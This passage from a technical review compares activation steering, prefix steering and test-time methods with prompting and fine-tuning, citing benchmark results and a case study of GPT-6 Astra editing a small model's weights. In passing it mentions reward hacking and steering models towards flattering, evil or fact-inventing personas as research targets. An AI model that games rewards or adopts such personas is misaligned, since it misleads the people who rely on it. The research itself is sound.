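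*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering* (Gao, 2026) starts from the fact that the same vector can work on one input and fail on another, which a single global direction for each concept doesn't explain. In *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) found that the dimensions within a vector also differ in their effects. On yes-or-no questions, steering all 128 dimensions of one attention head raised a Llama model's accuracy from 70.5% to 73.7%, while steering a single dimension raised it to 74.5%. Steering other dimensions lowered it. The researchers found the best dimension by trying 32, so some of its advantage may be luck.

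Some evidence also suggests that directions can carry more than a list of favoured words. Cheng and colleagues' confidence vectors from different datasets were very similar, and the one from Olmo pointed towards words such as "flawless" and away from "questionable", with no direct reference to backtracking. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025), vectors taken from a model before its reasoning training made the trained version backtrack, although they did not directly favour words such as "Wait". These results fit the hypothesis, but they also fit the weaker claim that some directions behave roughly linearly over a useful range.

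Steering needs only the weaker claim. Hewitt himself grants that adding vectors works well. A user who wants shorter reasoning needs to know that a given vector, at a given strength and layer, shortens it without harming the answers. A test can show this whether or not the vector represents "brevity". Minimally Invasive Steering doesn't assume that its shifts mean anything. Without the strong hypothesis, though, we can't infer much from a test at one strength about the effects at another, and two vectors that are safe separately still need to be tested together.

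## Compared with prompting

Adding an instruction to the prompt is the obvious alternative to most of these techniques, since it needs no training and works through any interface. Researchers who steer a model while it writes hope to control it more strongly than a prompt can, adjust the strength of that control, correct the text midway, and cause fewer side effects. The evidence for these advantages is uneven, and most of the direct comparisons test activation steering.

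### How strong is the effect?

For a while, prompting clearly outperformed steering. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) measured how well different methods could make two Gemma-2 models bring a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into their answers. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The final score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is low if any one of them is low. On the 2-billion-parameter model, prompting scored 0.73, steering with a vector of average differences scored 0.18, and steering with directions from a sparse autoencoder scored 0.15.

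Steering has improved since then. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) found that sparse autoencoders come close to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to the weights, on the same benchmark if a supervised procedure selects the features. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) trained vectors to imitate the effect of a prompt and added them at every layer. Their best version scored 0.87 on the smaller model and 1.12 on the 9-billion-parameter model, where prompting scored 1.08. On the smaller model, the answers contained more of the concept but were noticeably less relevant.

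A score based on three ratings misses many kinds of damage. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) introduced SteerScope, a suite of 15 metrics. One measures the intended effect, and eleven measure side effects, including lost knowledge, weaker mathematics, social bias and needless refusals. The other three cover transfer to other languages and dependence on the training data. The researchers tested 23 methods on the same two Gemma-2 models.

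Their main baseline was a prompt that another language model wrote for each concept. They also tried one fixed instruction to bring in the concept even where it made no sense. The table shows changes from the unsteered model on English instructions, with ratings from 0 to 2. A-PSR is the all-layer version of Heyman and Vandeputte's method.

| Method | 2B: concept gain | 2B: relevance loss | 9B: concept gain | 9B: relevance loss |
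|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored prompt | 0.96 | 0.11 | 1.08 | 0.04 |
| Fixed prompt | 0.77 | 0.30 | 1.45 | 0.51 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 1.41 | 0.20 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.82 | 0.19 |
| Average-difference vector | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.38 |

On the smaller model, A-PSR added over a third more of the concept than the tailored prompt did, but its answers lost more than four times as much relevance. At every strength tested on both models, any activation method that produced more of the concept than the tailored prompt also had a larger average loss on the eleven side-effect metrics.

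This result doesn't depend much on how the metrics are combined. Yang and colleagues recomputed the average with a million random sets of weights, and in more than 99.8% of them no other method scored higher than the tailored prompt. When the weights were concentrated on a few metrics, this held in 89% of cases on the smaller model and 92% on the larger.

Though unbeaten in this sense, the prompt is not the best choice for every purpose. On the smaller model, a user who cares about the concept and little else would do better with A-PSR. But a blunt prompt can also trade relevance for strength, and on the larger model the fixed sentence produced more of the concept than A-PSR did. A-PSR also needs enough training data. With only 24 labelled examples per concept instead of 144, it scored below both prompts on the larger model and below the tailored prompt on the smaller one.

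Both Gemma-2 models date from 2024 and are small by current standards, so the exact figures may not hold for newer, larger models. The tailored prompt and A-PSR both improved with model size, so it is unclear which would gain more from a much larger model. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) give some reason to expect prompting to keep its lead. They tested three other steering methods on models with up to 14 billion parameters and found that steering became less effective as models grew, and was far less effective on models trained to follow instructions than on their base versions.

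### Broad goals and exact ones

How well steering works depends on how specific the goal is. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that defines each goal at three levels of detail. The first level is a broad goal, which might be to sound autonomous. The second specifies how to do that, such as through self-directed choices, and the third requires an exact word, such as "self-authored".

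The following scores, from 0 to 4, combine ratings of the concept, instruction following and fluency. They are averages over personality, sentiment and language style for Gemma-2-9B. The RePS method trains a vector on pairs of good and bad answers.

| Goal | No steering | Prompt | Average-difference vector | RePS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad aim | 1.19 | 2.96 | 3.00 | 3.02 |
| Manner of expression | 1.18 | 3.21 | 2.85 | 2.72 |
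| Exact wording | 0.07 | 3.12 | 0.09 | 1.92 |

The average-difference and RePS vectors matched the prompt on broad aims. On exact wording, the average-difference vector was almost useless, and RePS was well behind the prompt. The tie on broad aims depended on the prompt having no examples. With three examples added, prompting scored 3.08 on a Qwen model and 3.33 on a Llama model, while the best vectors scored 2.79 and 2.87.

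A constant shift is poorly suited to making a model use a word exactly once, because it pushes every token in the same direction even after the word has appeared. Other kinds of guidance, such as masking, can handle exact requirements much better, so the weakness the benchmark shows in steering vectors does not extend to all guidance during generation.

Steering looks better when the goal is to keep something out. Macocco and colleagues found that prompting worked better than steering for adding any of 60 concepts, but worse for reducing toxicity in response to prompts designed to provoke it. Zhu and Zhu (2026) report a similar split in *One Token Can Be Enough*. Prompting worked well for positive sentiment, politeness and putting the final answer to a mathematics problem in a box. Steering worked better for refusing harmful requests and for leaving the box out. They suggest that models tend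 to box mathematical answers anyway, so an instruction to leave the box out has to overcome that tendency. If that is right, a steering vector is most useful when the model tends not to follow an instruction.

### Side effects are hard to foresee

A person who reads an instruction to mention bridges in every answer gets some idea of what may go wrong, but can't get that from reading a steering vector of 4,096 numbers. Researchers have therefore tried to predict a vector's side effects by comparing it with other vectors. If the vector for flattery points in nearly the same direction as the vector for inventing facts, they might expect adding either one to produce both behaviors.

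Comparing steering directions is a weak guide to side effects. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) covers 67 behaviours on three models and measures how steering each one changes the others. Similarity between the directions explained at most 23% of these effects. The paper also describes a system trained to rank the likely side effects and predict whether each behaviour will become stronger or weaker, which would at least show people where to test first.

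Side effects also change with the input. Yang and colleagues chose each method's strength using English instructions, then gave the smaller Gemma model instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The model kept all of its improvement on the combined score with the tailored prompt, 92% with A-PSR and 46% with the average-difference vector. The vector added as much of the concept as it had in English, but it reduced relevance and fluency more than twice as much. The gap was much smaller on the larger model, which kept 95% of its improvement with the prompt, 96% with A-PSR and 88% with the vector.

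Unintended changes can also be helpful. Some weak vectors slightly improved the smaller model's accuracy on MMLU, a set of academic questions, and reversing them removed the improvement or lowered accuracy. Users can hardly rely on such gains, because the concept in the vector need not be related to the questions.

### A dial with a short range

A user can adjust a steering vector's strength by any amount, whereas the wording of a prompt offers only coarse control. Whether this is an advantage depends on how much of the range of strengths is usable. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, tested this for seven behaviours, including flattery, refusal and a preference for immediate rewards, in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

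Raj first chose a layer for each behaviour, then looked for the strength that gave the largest effect while keeping losses on three general benchmarks within 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. Raj then tested these settings, unchanged, on new questions. A setting passed if it still changed the behaviour and kept every benchmark loss within the limit. Of the settings that applied any steering, 37.5% passed at the 1-point limit, 72.7% at 3 points and 76.8% at 5 points.

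The effects on the behaviour carried over well, with a correlation of 0.945 between old and new questions. Most of the uncertainty was about damage to the model's other abilities. The 1-point test may be stricter than it sounds, because a setting had to pass at the lower end of a 95% confidence interval. If steering changed the result on one question in twenty without altering overall accuracy, the margin of error on 1,500 questions would be about 1.1 points, enough to fail. Some settings may therefore have failed at that limit because the test had too few questions, not because steering did real damage. Some settings that passed still harmed abilities outside the three benchmarks.

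Xu and colleagues also found that the useful range of strengths was limited. As they raised the strength, the concept became more prominent, but instruction following and fluency eventually fell, so a moderate setting gave the best combined score. People can find such a setting for a particular model and goal, but it may not suit another layer, behaviour or model.

### Prompts act on some tokens more than others

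Prompting and activation steering are closely related because both change a model's hidden states. A prompt influences later tokens only through these changes, which researchers can measure. Heyman and Vandeputte took an answer that a model had written under an instruction and ran it through the model again without the instruction. Subtracting the hidden states without the instruction from those with it gives the shift that the instruction caused at each token.

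The shift was far from constant. An instruction to flatter the user produced large shifts at the ends of sentences and at points where the answer could turn towards or away from flattery, and very small shifts elsewhere. An ordinary steering vector acts with the same strength everywhere. Heyman and Vandeputte therefore let the strength depend on the current hidden state $h$:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\,\lambda(h)\,v, \qquad \lambda(h) = \max(0,\; w \cdot h + b)$$

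Here $v$ is the steering vector and $\alpha$ the overall strength. Training sets $v$, $w$ and $b$ so that the steered hidden states match those that the prompt produced. The training data includes only answers in which the prompt worked.

The next table shows how strongly the answers expressed the intended trait, from 0 to 100, averaged over evil, flattering and fact-inventing personas. The researchers adjusted each vector until the steered answers were as coherent as the prompted ones.

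| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average-difference vector, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Imitates the prompt, constant strength, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| Imitates the prompt, varying strength, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Imitates the prompt, constant strength, every layer | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Imitates the prompt, varying strength, every layer | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
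| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

Varying the strength clearly helps when the vector acts at one layer. The benefit mostly disappears when there is a vector at every layer, and on the smallest model a constant strength worked better. Heyman and Vandeputte suggest that later layers can redistribute a constant shift to the tokens where it is needed. Imitating a successful prompt and acting at every layer seem to matter more than varying the strength, even though the uneven effect of prompts inspired the method.

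The method also needs a working prompt to imitate, so someone still has to find one. It can improve on that prompt's average effect because the training data leaves out the cases where the prompt failed.

### Shifting one token instead of adding one

Zhu and Zhu approach the relationship mathematically, through attention. Each earlier token $j$ has an attention weight $a_j$ and a content vector $c_j$, and the output of an attention head is the weighted average of the content:

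$$o = \frac{\sum_j a_j c_j}{\sum_j a_j}$$

Suppose someone adds a token $p$ to the end of a prompt whose last token was $n$. The sum on top gains $a_p c_p$, and the sum below gains $a_p$. Shifting the hidden state of token $n$ can have the same effect on the output if the shifted token has

$$a'_n = a_n + a_p, \qquad c'_n = \frac{a_n c_n + a_p c_p}{a_n + a_p}$$

If the old token had a weight of 2 and the added one a weight of 1, the shifted token needs a weight of 3 and content that is two-thirds old and one-third new. A single shift has to produce both. Zhu and Zhu prove that such a shift exists if some direction changes the token's weight without changing its content.

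The theorem covers one attention head in one layer, for one later token, with everything else held fixed. The same shift works exactly for some other tokens, and the error for the rest grows at most in proportion to how far they lie outside that group. Longer prompts add conditions, which makes a match harder to maintain. In tests on a 7-billion-parameter model, the error rose with distance and with the number of tokens, much as the theory predicts. These results don't prove that a vector can reproduce the effect of a whole prompt throughout a long answer.

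#### Steering only at the start

If shifting one token can act like adding one to the prompt, steering may not need to last for the whole answer. Zhu and Zhu tested this with Prefix Steering, which starts at the last token of the prompt and stops after one or five tokens. They used ordinary average-difference vectors because the shifts in their proof depend on the specific prompt and text.

In one example, steering only the last token of a harmful request led the model to begin its answer with "Sorry" and continue to refuse with no further steering. Across four models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters and five tasks, brief steering often kept much of the effect of steering every token, with less loss of accuracy on general or mathematical questions. Steering every token was still stronger in some cases. Brief steering also affected the format of a final answer that came after a passage of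 reasoning, long after the steering had stopped.

Making the shift stronger can partly make up for steering fewer tokens. For a single attention head, the closest match comes from multiplying the strength by the total attention weight on all the steered tokens, divided by the weight on the one token still steered. If later tokens attend equally to five steered tokens, a shift on just one of them would need to be about five times as strong. Matching full steering this closely is not always desirable, because it may also reproduce the damage from steering.

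The experiments don't show what makes the effect last. The shift might leave a trace in the hidden states that affects later tokens, or it might only change the first few words, which then influence the rest of the text. For example, a refusal is the natural continuation after "Sorry" for almost any model.

### Correcting the text midway

Only guidance during generation can react to the model's mistakes, but most steering vectors add the same shift whether the answer is going well or badly. Single-token Prefix Steering can't react either, because it ends before the answer begins.

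The best evidence for correcting a model midway through generation comes from methods that monitor the text as it develops, such as the controller built by Xia and colleagues. Editing the chain of thought also worked better than prompts that researchers had briefly optimised.

Kortukov and colleagues compared their method, which uses forecasts to choose each sentence, with steering vectors. That comparison does not show how much the method would add to a well-written instruction. Zhu and Zhu leave open how brief steering would perform in longer texts that need control at several stages. Correcting the model midway is most plausibly an advantage in such texts, because an instruction given at the start can't cover every mistake the model might make.

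### Adding guidance to a good prompt

Steering can be combined with prompting. Heyman and Vandeputte tested the two methods separately and together on format instructions from IFEval. Across four models, prompting alone satisfied 61.8% to 85.7% of the instructions, and a single-layer steering vector alone satisfied 54.9% to 66.1%. With the vector added to the prompt, the figures rose to 83.2% to 93.1%. Coherence, rated from 0 to 100, fell by 0.2 to 6 points.

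On every model, combining the prompt with the vector worked better than using either alone, but the comparison somewhat favours the combination. The vectors were learned from answers that already satisfied each type of instruction, while the prompt included no such examples. Adding a few might have narrowed the gap. Some instructions also contain a number, such as how many sections to write, and a single vector for "sections" cannot specify whether the user wants two or three.

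### What access each method needs

Prompting's other advantage is that almost anyone can use it. The methods below require progressively more access to the model, although a provider can apply any of them for a user.

| Access | What a user can do with it |
|---|---|
| Send a prompt and receive an answer | Prompting, best-of-N |
| Continue the model from a partial answer | Choosing among candidate steps, correcting visible text |
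| Write into the reasoning | Controllers, inserted reminders, early stopping |
| Read and change next-token logits | Reweighting tokens, custom masks |
| Read and change hidden states | Steering vectors, Prefix Steering, probes |

Commercial interfaces always provide the first kind of access, but most providers of closed models don't let users write into the model's reasoning. Welleck and colleagues reported in 2024 that these providers increasingly withhold next-token probabilities too. Most reweighting methods must also change these probabilities before the model picks a token, not just read them. Masking is the main exception to these restrictions, because several providers run it themselves.

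Activation steering requires the most access to the model, since the user has to run the model or persuade whoever runs it to add the vector. The comparisons with prompting therefore come from open-weight models. An outside user of a closed model that returns only text cannot add a steering vector, but can still improve the prompt or generate several answers and choose among them.

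## Compared with fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can do much of what guidance does, and it adds no computation during generation. In theory, both methods target the same tilted distribution, but in practice they approximate it with different errors and require different amounts of compute. The methods also overlap, because some steering vectors are equivalent to small weight changes.

### Reaching the tilted distribution by training

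A perfectly fine-tuned model would give each token the probability set by the exact next-token rule, just as a perfectly guided model would. In the earlier A/B example with a compulsory good ending, both would start with A 31% of the time. The guided system has to work out the value of each prefix as it writes, whereas fine-tuning stores the effect of those values in the weights, so each token needs only one pass through the network.

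Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a common way to fine-tune on human preferences, relies on this equivalence. Solving the formula for the tilted distribution for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{p^*(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z$$

$Z$ is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when two answers are compared. DPO therefore needs no separate reward model. For each pair in which people preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$, it trains the new distribution $q$ to increase

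$$\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{q(y_w \mid x)}{p(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{q(y_l \mid x)}{p(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ converts a reward gap into a probability. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred answer while halving that of the other. The implied reward gap is about 0.14, which corresponds to people preferring the first answer 53% of the time.

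Best-of-N has an equivalent in training too. Let $C(y)$ be the share of the model's own answers to a prompt that score below $y$. If ties are rare, best-of-N returns $y$ with probability

$$N\, p(y)\, C(y)^{N-1}$$

This is the tilted distribution for a reward of $\log C$ with $\beta = 1/(N-1)$. Training with that reward teaches the model to write in one attempt what it would otherwise find by making N attempts and picking the best. Balashankar and colleagues note that this objective is already popular as best-of-N distillation.

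Neither guidance nor fine-tuning reaches the target exactly. Learned guides make errors that build up over a long text, and ThinkLogit closed only 30% of the gap to a model fully fine-tuned for reasoning. Fine-tuning has to fit every prompt with one set of weights, and the model learns only from the answers it samples during training. If one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, eight attempts at a problem will all fail 99.9% of the time. Sparse Inference-time Alignment sometimes matched heavily post-trained models, so the trained model isn't always the better approximation. Training also fixes the trade-off between reward and distance from the original model, whereas a user can change the strength of guidance for every prompt.

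### The best training depends on the decoding

Developers often fine-tune a model and then also search over its answers. The model that performs best when it writes one answer may not perform best when a system generates four answers and keeps the best one.

Suppose every answer from one fine-tuned model beats 70% of the original model's answers. Half of a second fine-tuned model's answers beat 95% of the original's, and the other half beat only 5%. The table shows each model's chance of beating the original when both get the same number of attempts. The last column represents an attacker who asks four times and uses the worst answer.

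| Fine-tuned model | One answer | Best of four | Worst of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 70% | 24% | 99% |
| Erratic | 50% | 76% | 24% |

The steady model wins with one answer but loses badly with four, because the best of the original model's four answers is usually above its 70th percentile. Training should therefore use the transformed reward described earlier, but Balashankar and colleagues show that its exact form is hard to find because it depends on the trained model, which in turn depends on the transformation. Alternating between updating the model and updating the transformation would take too much computation for real models.

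Their practical method replaces each reward with its percentile among the original model's answers to the same prompt, applies a function chosen for the decoding procedure, and trains as usual on the result. For best-of-four, the function should favour the highest percentiles, because an answer at percentile $u$ beats the original model's best of four with probability $u^4$. Moving from the 50th to the 60th percentile adds about 7 percentage points to the chance of winning, while moving from the 90th to the 100th adds 34. For an attacker's worst-of-four, differences between the lowest percentiles matter most.

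The gain of up to 3–8% reported earlier covers tests of harmlessness with worst-of-N. Using untransformed percentiles also worked well for single answers and made reward hacking less severe. A developer who plans to add best-of-N later therefore has reason to train for it from the start. This is harder when users will decode in different ways, because no single set of weights is best for every decoding method.

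### How many answers before training is cheaper?

Training is expensive once, and guidance costs a little every time. If $C_{\text{train}}$ is the computation for training, and $c_{\text{guided}}$ and $c_{\text{plain}}$ are the computation for one guided answer and one ordinary answer, training becomes cheaper after

$$n = \frac{C_{\text{train}}}{c_{\text{guided}} - c_{\text{plain}}}$$

answers. Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Preference Optimization*, provide figures for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Their method, TPO, revises whole drafts, so it is at the edge of what counts as guidance during generation. The model writes several answers and a reward model scores them. The model then explains in words why the highest scorer is better than the lowest, suggests improvements and writes new answers. After two such rounds in the main tests, the system returns the answer with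 the highest score.

Li and colleagues estimate that preference training for this model takes 72,840 PFLOPs (one PFLOP is $10^{15}$ arithmetic operations) and that TPO takes 9.3 PFLOPs per query. At that rate, TPO uses as much compute as the training after about 7,800 queries. A service that handles a million queries a day would reach that number in about 11 minutes.

Most guidance methods require much less computation than TPO, so fine-tuning breaks even with them only after many more answers. The figures in the table are for answers of 1,000 tokens, assuming two operations per parameter per token, so an unguided answer from the 70-billion-parameter model takes about 0.14 PFLOPs. Only the TPO figure includes the computation for reading prompts and scoring finished answers.

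| Guidance | Extra PFLOPs per answer | Answers before training is cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| TPO | 9.2 | 8,000 |
| Best of 16 answers | 2.1 | 35,000 |
| Guide as large as the model, one pass per token | 0.14 | 520,000 |
| Guide a tenth as large, one pass per token | 0.014 | 5.2 million |

A steering vector adds so little computation to each output that the total might never exceed the computation needed for fine-tuning. This comparison assumes that a guide already exists, but training a value model or a process verifier can take a lot of computation. The break-even number of outputs is the computation for fine-tuning minus the computation for training the guide, divided by the computation that steering adds to each output.

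The calculation also assumes that both methods produce equally good answers. With TPO, the 70-billion-parameter model, which had no preference training, beat Meta's preference-trained version on nearly all benchmarks. Meta's version learned from different data and rewards, so the comparison isn't controlled. Li and colleagues therefore also trained a DPO version with preferences from the same reward model that guides TPO. TPO also requires a model that can understand and act on its own critiques, and Li and colleagues found that this limits how much it helps weaker models.

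Counting operations leaves out waiting time and staff. It also counts all operations equally, though processors usually run more efficiently in training than when they generate text one token at a time, which favours training. But fine-tuning has to be repeated whenever the goal or the underlying model changes, so the query count starts again. Ten goals with 2,000 queries each add up to 20,000 queries, but TPO would still take fewer operations than ten training runs.

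### Steering vectors as trained weights

Many layers compute $Wh + b$, where the bias $b$ is the same for every token. Adding a fixed steering vector to the output of such a layer therefore has the same effect as adding it to the bias. Separate software can add the vector during generation while the model stays frozen. Saving the vector as part of the model produces the same output but counts as fine-tuning.

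Changing the matrix $W$ is more flexible than adding a fixed vector, because a small change $\Delta W$ shifts the output by $\Delta W h$, which varies with the hidden state $h$. In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) use this kind of first-order equivalence, which holds for small changes, to work out when steering can reproduce fine-tuning. A fixed vector can do so only where the shift is nearly the same for every token.

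A fixed shift is often enough. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) added one vector after each layer and trained only those vectors with reinforcement learning. The model attempted each mathematics problem several times, and each attempt earned a reward of 1 for a correct answer in the required box and 0 otherwise. For comparison, they also trained all the model's weights with the same kind of reward. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, on six mathematics benchmarks.

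| Model | Before training | Vectors only | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.3 | 23.2 | 22.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.2 | 36.4 | 37.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 26.1 | 42.3 | 41.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 18.1 | 33.9 | 33.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 24.8 | 43.3 | 43.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 21.7 | 26.1 | 26.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.9 | 9.1 | 11.5 |

The vectors came within one percentage point of full training on every model except the last, where they achieved about 70% of the gain. For the 14-billion-parameter model, they contained 245,000 numbers. The memory the training algorithm needed for its own records fell from 13.8 gigabytes to 240 kilobytes. The system still had to generate all the practice solutions, so the total saving was much smaller.

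Qwen2.5-1.5B's starting score of 0.3% probably reflects how it presented its answers more than its mathematical ability. Training can also improve a model more than full reinforcement learning on a few benchmarks does. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-7B scored 74.7% with vectors and 77.3% with full reinforcement learning, while a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning scored 88.1%.

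*Label-Free Steering* (Vakada, Li and Ji, 2026) also removed the need for correct answers. Its system samples several solutions to each problem, treats the most common answer as correct, and trains bias vectors, about 100,000 numbers in total, to produce it. Qwen2.5-7B reached 76.7% on MATH-500, slightly above the 75.5% it reached with real labels. The vectors were trained on those same 500 problems, though without their answers, so accuracy on 4,500 other problems is a better test. The vectors raised that accuracy from 46.3% to 70.9%. Full fine-tuning on majority votes did better on some benchmarks, by 0.3 to 4.3 points.

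A majority vote can't reward a method the model hardly ever uses, so this result suggests the vectors mainly make the model more consistent. Training on the votes gives a single answer much of the benefit of sampling many.

Changing a model's weights may still have an advantage on unfamiliar inputs. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* describes fine-tuning a model twice, once towards a behaviour and once towards its opposite, then adding the difference between the two weight changes to the model's weights. The effect often carried over to unfamiliar inputs better than that of activation steering, up to the point where the model's general abilities began to suffer.

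### GPT-6 Astra's edit of a small model

In November 2026 a weight edit drew wide attention, and other researchers soon identified it as a form of steering. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to improve the mathematics of Qwen3.5-0.8B without gradient training, the usual method of adjusting weights to reduce errors. This small model often gets stuck repeating itself until it runs out of tokens. Astra changed 131,072 weights, or about 0.016% of the total. Franzen (2026), in *'Like gene editing for neural networks'*, gives the results, in percent:

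| Measure | Original | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 accuracy | 7.9 | 48.1 |
| GSM8K accuracy | 13.8 | 67.1 |
| IFEval accuracy | 21.0 | 62.3 |
| MATH-500 answers that hit the token limit | 93.0 | 33.1 |

Takehi and colleagues presented the edit as an example of a language model reading and writing weights natively. Honnibal (2026) objected in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post* that this was true only of their experiments on tiny networks. For Qwen, Astra wrote Python programs and could test the model on up to 50 batches of problems, much as a human engineer would. According to Franzen, the attempt took 20.3 hours, including 4.7 hours waiting during a service outage.

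The edit itself is simple. It acts on 64 neurons in each of two layers. If $o$ is what those neurons together add to the hidden state and $u$ is a fixed direction of length 1, the edit changes their contribution to

$$o' = o - 6\,(u \cdot o)\,u$$

If the neurons originally pushed the state by 0.1 along $u$, they now push it by 0.5 in the opposite direction. Everything perpendicular to $u$ stays the same.

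Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, recognised this as activation steering in a fixed direction, with a strength that depends linearly on the current activations. After a prompt that named looping as a possible problem, Astra had found the direction in a familiar way, by comparing short invented texts with and without repetition. Using these texts was a good idea on Astra's part, as they worked substantially better than Qwen's real output. The San Diego team then improved the edit further by training a separate vector to set the strength.

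In *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, Barry (2026) replaced Astra's trial-and-error choice of weights with a standard optimisation method. In about two runs of roughly a minute each, this method found an edit that does the same job but changes only an eighth as many weights.

#### A weight edit that three vectors can replace

*A Bias in Disguise* (Syed, 2026) added a comparison that the original demonstration lacked, with ordinary training of equally few weights. Syed trained only the weights with the largest gradients, using correct answers that the model had written with its thinking mode off. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, changing 1,398 weights raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 15.4% to about 43%. Training on fifty examples for two minutes on one graphics processor was enough to reach about 40%.

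Choosing the right weights mattered for small edits but not for large ones. Training 1,398 randomly chosen weights gave 16.3%, while training 139,750 random weights, slightly more than Astra changed, gave 43.4%. An edit's small size relative to the whole model is therefore weak evidence that someone has located the fault precisely.

Most of the 1,398 weights carried signals from four internal channels in the first three layers, and those channels hardly varied from token to token. One had an average activation of 2.24 and a standard deviation of 0.18. Changing the weights that carry this channel by $\Delta$ adds roughly $2.24\,\Delta$ to the hidden state at every token. Qwen3.5-0.8B has no bias terms in these layers, so training used these weights to add a constant instead.

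Syed tested this explanation by training only the weights on those four channels, calculating the three constant vectors they should produce (one per layer) and adding the vectors to the original model. On the first 96 problems of MATH-500, the original model scored 11.5%, the edited model 42.7% and the original model with the vectors 45.8%. The vectors reproduced the edit's accuracy, but the model finished its reasoning on only 57 problems with the vectors, compared with 69 with the edit. The test also covered only Syed's own edit, not Astra's, which acts in later layers and varies with the input.

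### New ability or a removed obstacle?

An edit can help a model finish a solution it could already work out, or it can change how the model works the problem out. *Weight-Space Programming Changes How an LLM Uses Python for Computational Biology* (2026) draws this distinction and notes that results vary substantially between editing runs. The distinction isn't sharp, because a language model gives almost every text some probability, so all steering raises the probability of texts the model could already have written. One practical check is whether the same model reaches a similar score under a different ordinary setting.

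Syed's edits mostly bring Qwen3.5-0.8B's thinking mode up to the accuracy the unedited model already has with thinking off. With thinking off, the unedited model scored 41.0% on MATH-500, close to the edited model's results in thinking mode. On GSM8K it scored 55.5% with thinking off, while Syed's larger edit reached 56.1% with thinking on. The similarity is partly by design, because Syed's training examples were answers generated with thinking off. Syed concludes that the edits make thinking usable but add little reasoning ability. *Edits Without Abilities* (2026) likewise reports that follow-up analyses traced Astra's gain to removing loops from a pathological baseline.

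Astra's attempt on another small model, Gemma 3 270M, supports this account. That model rarely loops, and Astra couldn't meaningfully improve its mathematics. Barry reports that Takehi and colleagues concluded that editing could remove an obstacle hiding an ability but could not add an ability the model lacks.

Removing an obstacle can still help a lot. Syed ran Astra's edit with a limit of 32,768 tokens, then combined it with the 139,750-weight edit at half strength.

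| Edit | Answers finished | Finished answers that were correct | All answers finished and correct | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra's | 67.8% | 76.8% | 52.1% | 21,966 |
| Syed's, 1,398 weights | 87.6% | 52.2% | 45.7% | 6,861 |
| Astra's with Syed's larger edit at half strength | 91.8% | 67.8% | 62.2% | 11,523 |

The combination scores about 21 points higher than the model with thinking off, though the token limits and sampling settings differ. Syed suggests that Astra's edit may improve the reasoning, while the weakened constant push makes the model stop when it is done. The higher accuracy of Astra's finished answers doesn't establish this, because those answers may be for easier problems.

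It is harder to say whether trained steering vectors give a model new abilities, partly because the answer depends on what counts as new. Sinii and colleagues see the vectors' success as evidence that reinforcement learning mostly strengthens behaviour already present in the base model. A vector that is identical for every problem can't contain the solution to a particular one, but it could make the model check its work more often or set out its steps more carefully. A model that lacks the necessary facts or methods has to get them from elsewhere, such as new training data or documents in the prompt.

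### Control that developers train in

Developers can fine-tune a model to respond to a setting in the prompt, so its behaviour need not be the same for every user. A common example now is a setting for how much the model reasons. OpenAI trained its open-weight gpt-oss models to read a low, medium or high effort level from the system prompt and to reason for longer at the higher levels. Qwen3.5 has a cruder switch that turns thinking on or off.

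Under the standard objective, such training can use a different reward for each setting. For instance, a developer could give 1 for a correct answer and subtract a penalty for every 1,000 tokens. With a penalty of 0.1, another 5,000 tokens are worthwhile only if they raise the chance of a correct answer by at least 50 percentage points. With a penalty of 0.01, 5 points is enough. One set of weights can then approximate the tilted distributions for both penalties, and the user selects between them with a word.

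This removes some of the usual advantages of guidance. The setting works through a text interface, needs no access to the model's reasoning and adds no second model. Training can also teach the model to put its effort where a problem needs it, whereas budget forcing uses only a token count. But users can choose only from the levels the developer provides, and a level normally changes the average length without guaranteeing a maximum. Someone who needs an answer within 3,000 tokens still has to count them and cut the reasoning off.

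A trained setting can also fail, as the looping in Qwen3.5-0.8B shows. The model's thinking mode is meant to improve answers, but it did far better on MATH-500 with the mode off. Someone with access to the weights could fix the looping with a few vectors, but users with only a text interface would have to avoid the mode.

### Choosing between them

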